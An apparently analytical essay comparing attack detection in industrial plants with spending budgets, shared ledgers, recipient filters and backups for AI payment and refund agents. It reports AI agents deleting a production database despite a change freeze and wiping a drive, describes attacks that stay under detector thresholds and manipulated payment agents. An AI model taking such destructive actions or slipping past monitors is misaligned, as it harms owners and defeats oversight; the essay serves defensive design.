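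The permitted lag also keeps growing. Under this CUSUM test, it reaches 30 cm after 90 minutes.

An independent cut-off doesn't have this weakness. Suppose a float switch at 100 cm closes the inlet directly, without using the level sensor, the controller or the network. If the valve takes a minute to close, the water stops at 101 cm, however long the attack lasts and even if nobody detects it. But the switch protects only against overflow. Falsely high readings could still lead the controller to empty the tank and run a pump dry, so the plant needs a low-level switch as well.

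### What the experiments found

Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each, on the real tank. With the stateless test, the attacks could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. The CUSUM test prevented a spill at a setting that produced a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

They consider that rate tolerable, and it may be for one tank. But it amounts to eight or nine false alarms a day, and a plant with 100 such detectors would have about 850. The estimate is also based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

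CUSUM also did better on recordings from a large American water facility and in a simulation of a power grid's frequency. Most of the earlier work Urbina and colleagues reviewed used stateless tests. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) supports their finding mathematically. For a system with two outputs and a false-alarm rate between 1 and 10 percent, the upper bound on the error an undetected attack could cause was at least twice as large with a common stateless test as with CUSUM.

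A better model of the plant also delays damage, though no model prevented it indefinitely. In another stage of the test plant, water with a pH below 5 damages pipes and filter membranes. An undetected attack could reach that level in under three minutes when the detector used a linear model, but needed more than five minutes when the detector used the best nonlinear model.

Another improvement is to check the direction of the residuals. Ordinary residuals fall on both sides of zero, but an attacker who wants to overfill a tank has to push the readings one way. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a test for one-sided residuals, which forces the attacker to mix in some of the opposite sign to avoid detection.

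False commands are harder to hide than false readings, because an attacker can't fully predict how the plant will respond to a command. In the grid simulation, a controller that kept correcting for as long as an error persisted eventually cancelled the effect of an undetected attack. The temporary deviation in frequency could still be large, and Urbina and colleagues note that a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can permanently damage generators.

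All these results assume that the attack affects the residuals. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can make the readings match the predictions while moving the plant to any state. Then no threshold limits the damage, and protecting the plant depends on equipment the attacker can't reach, such as the float switch.

### A reactor that stayed safe

The most encouraging case is the simulated chemical reactor that Cárdenas and colleagues studied. It normally runs at a pressure of 2,700 kPa and becomes unsafe above 3,000. When they falsified the pressure reading as crudely as possible, with no detector in place, the reactor still took nearly 20 hours to pass the limit.

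This slowness let them choose high thresholds. Their CUSUM test raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated runs of 40 hours each, yet it detected simple attacks within a couple of hours. It missed attacks designed to stay below the thresholds for 20 hours, but the pressure remained safe. An attacker who used up the whole allowance at once achieved little, because the reactor had barely begun to respond before the attacker was limited to tiny errors.

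Cárdenas and colleagues warn that this reactor is unusually resilient and that many large plants aren't. The result therefore depends as much on the reactor as on the detector. In a process that responds in seconds, the same high thresholds might allow serious damage.

### A budget for the refund agent

The refund agent's cap of 100 euros per payment works like the stateless test, because it limits the size of each step but not the number of steps. With a cap c and n payments, a thief can take

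nc

Forty payments overnight could cost the shop 4,000 euros. If the shop also sets a total budget B for each day, the most it can lose in a day is

min(nc, B)

With a budget of 300 euros, the forty payments could cost at most 300 euros in total. According to *APEX* (2026), the software can guarantee this limit only if it checks the budget before each payment settles.

*AGATE* (2026) describes a ledger that limits the amount per call, the total amount and the number of uses. It deducts from these limits when it approves a call, before the tool runs, so two simultaneous payments can't both use the same remaining budget. When it can't determine the amount of a call, a permission with an amount limit doesn't cover that call.

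A daily budget resets each morning, so a theft that nobody notices for 30 days could still take 9,000 euros. Adding a monthly budget would limit the loss. *Provable Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month, so five maximum payments use up the monthly budget.

As with the tank, a tighter limit interferes with normal work. Suppose the shop's genuine refunds average 180 euros a day and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60. A daily budget of 300 euros would be too small on about 8 days a year, and a budget of 240 on about 58. Each time, a customer would have to wait or the owner would have to approve the refund.

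A thief could also use up the budget before the agent refunds Anna. *Agenra* describes a similar problem in ordinary work, where an early call uses up a permission that a later step needs.

### Several agents, several sessions

If the shop runs four refund agents and gives each a daily budget of 300 euros, it can lose 1,200 euros a day. If every new session starts with a fresh budget, the loss has no limit, because an attacker can keep starting sessions. All agents and sessions that can spend the shop's money therefore need to share one ledger.

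Retries can cause the same problem without any attacker. A payment tool may fail to reply, leaving the agent unsure whether the payment went through, so it tries again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that single-use tokens don't prevent this, because each attempt may obtain a new authorisation. Its system, CapLease, ties the authorisation to the action itself and limits how many times that action may run.

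Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has moved in this direction. It records a user's permission in a signed document called a mandate. According to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), AP2 did not at first require software to stop an agent from using the same mandate twice. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, allows a standing mandate to cover several payments only while all its cumulative limits hold, as Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Mandate*. *ActWithin* (2026) adds that a mandate can also set a maximum number of payments.

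A valid signature doesn't prove that the user wanted a purchase, because an attacker may have misled the agent before it signed. This is Aviv and colleagues' main criticism of AP2. A cumulative limit restricts how much such a purchase can cost, but it doesn't remove the problem.

The agent also must not be able to change the budget. Stating the budget in the prompt isn't enough, even for a model trained to follow budgets. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trained agents to stay within stated limits on steps, tokens and calls. The training helped, but no method produced perfect compliance. *Agent Contracts* (2026) likewise treats budgets in prompts as best effort and relies on software that stops the agent between calls.

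Approving an exception shouldn't raise the limit either. In an example from *Provable Authority* (2026), the purchasing agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier. Two people have to approve the payment, and the agent's limits of $5,000 and $25,000 stay the same for its next proposal.

### Payments to approved recipients

A list of approved recipients limits where money can go but not how much can be sent. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks, written by people for a competition with prize money, against 14 models acting as payment agents in a simulated bank. Under the three policies that limited payments to approved recipients, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without a payment filter. With a filter that checked every payment, they did so in none of 69,297 runs.

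In 25,370 of the filtered runs, however, the agent paid an approved recipient. Uchibeke, whose company developed the filter's specification, did not judge whether these payments were legitimate. Many probably were, in the sense that the policy told the agent to make them. But every request came from someone trying to trick the bank, and the results don't give the total amount paid. If an approved recipient were working with the attacker, only the limits on amounts would restrict the loss.

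### Harm from a single action

A budget limits the harm from stolen money because stealing half as much does half the harm. A limit on quantity does little against harms that can happen all at once.

Disclosing a secret is the clearest example of harm done inside the limits. In the NOMOS tests, one permitted email contained a user's passport and credit card numbers. A limit of ten emails a day would not have stopped it, and neither would a limit on length, since both numbers fit in a very short email.

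Access to an account is similar. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may buy a service, get a refund, and still hold a working credential for it. The budget shows no loss, but the agent can do something it couldn't do before. A free account can have the same effect.

An agent can also delete an entire database or drive in a single step. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites two cases from the AI Incident Database. In July 2025, an agent deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the freeze, but no software enforced it. In the other, an agent clearing a project's cache deleted an entire drive. A limit of one deletion per day would have allowed both.

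For a power grid, the equivalent is a badly timed command, such as opening a breaker when the other lines are already heavily loaded. A limit of one breaker an hour would not prevent it.

A limit on the number of actions can reduce the probability of such harm, if not its size. Suppose each action has an independent probability p of causing irreversible harm, and the owner will accept a total probability of at most ε. The agent may then take at most

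K = ln(1 − ε) / ln(1 − p)

actions, rounded down. If p is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 percent, K is 100. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) derives a more general version, which also allows for runs that end for other reasons. It warns that the result holds only if the probabilities stay constant and don't depend on the limit. This is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker who controls the agent will choose the harmful action first.

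### What stands behind the limits

An industrial plant usually has physical protection that doesn't depend on the whitelist. A relief valve opens when the pressure is too high, and a protective relay disconnects an overloaded line. These devices respond to the physical state, so they work whether the cause is an attack, a mistake or a broken sensor.

Safety systems protect a plant only if they are truly separate from its control system. Umer, Jilani and colleagues include TRITON in their list of industrial incidents. This malware interfered with the safety controllers meant to shut a plant down in an emergency. A mechanical valve is harder to reach from a network than a programmable safety controller.

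An agent's owner has to build the equivalent from several parts, none of which covers everything:

| Harm | Protection | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or altered records | Backups that the agent can't change | Work since the last backup, and the time needed to restore it |
| Wrong payments | A delay during which the owner can cancel | Payments that nobody checks in time |
| Disclosed secrets | Human approval before sending | Disclosures that the person fails to notice |

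With a nightly backup, the agent can destroy at most a day's work, however many records it deletes. This limit is as firm as the float switch, provided that the backup works and the agent can't access it. But once a passport number has been disclosed, nobody can make it secret again, so safeguards have to prevent the disclosure itself.

That often means human approval, which is much less dependable than a valve. Judging by Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, people approve almost everything after enough requests. Approval is more useful when requests are rare and state the consequence of the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends describing what the action would complete, given the earlier steps. For example, a request to send a file would warn that it contains data copied from the company's invoices, which the recipient's name alone would not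 reveal.

Plants also give people more time to notice a problem. The reactor took many hours to become dangerous, whereas an agent can send a payment in a second. Delaying the payment gives the owner some time to notice too.

Automatic responses need their own tests, because a false alarm could trigger them. Cárdenas and colleagues tested a response that replaced suspicious readings with the model's estimates, lowering the thresholds to cause false alarms. The reactor's pressure never exceeded 2,800 kPa, so a mistaken response was safe there. An agent's owner could similarly check what happens when software mistakenly cancels a genuine payment.

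### Measuring the worst undetected loss

Grid and plant operators could draw Urbina and colleagues' curve for each critical quantity. The researchers recommend counting false alarms in recordings from working systems and measuring the attacks in simulations, to avoid damaging a real plant. The recordings should cover months of operation, including maintenance. Running the simulations with and without the independent safety devices would show how much of the protection comes from the detector.

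No comparable curve exists for the agents described here. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker controlled the agent and counted the attacks that Sapien's policies allowed, but they did not measure how much harm each attack could do. Testers could control an agent for a day and try to cause the greatest possible loss, using several sessions and agents at once. They would measure the money lost, the records that nobody could restore and the secrets disclosed. They could repeat the test with different budgets to see how much loss a tighter limit prevents, and count the genuine tasks that each budget blocks over several weeks.

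Backups need a separate trial in which staff restore a deleted system and measure how much is missing and how long it takes.

Investigators could then use incident records to find out how much numerical limits matter overall, by recalculating the loss in each past incident as if a given budget had been in force. Suppose 100 incidents cost 10 million euros in total. If the budget would have reduced this to 2 million, limits on amounts would deserve most of the effort. If 8 million came from single disclosures and deletions, the effort would be better spent on backups and keeping secrets away from the agent.
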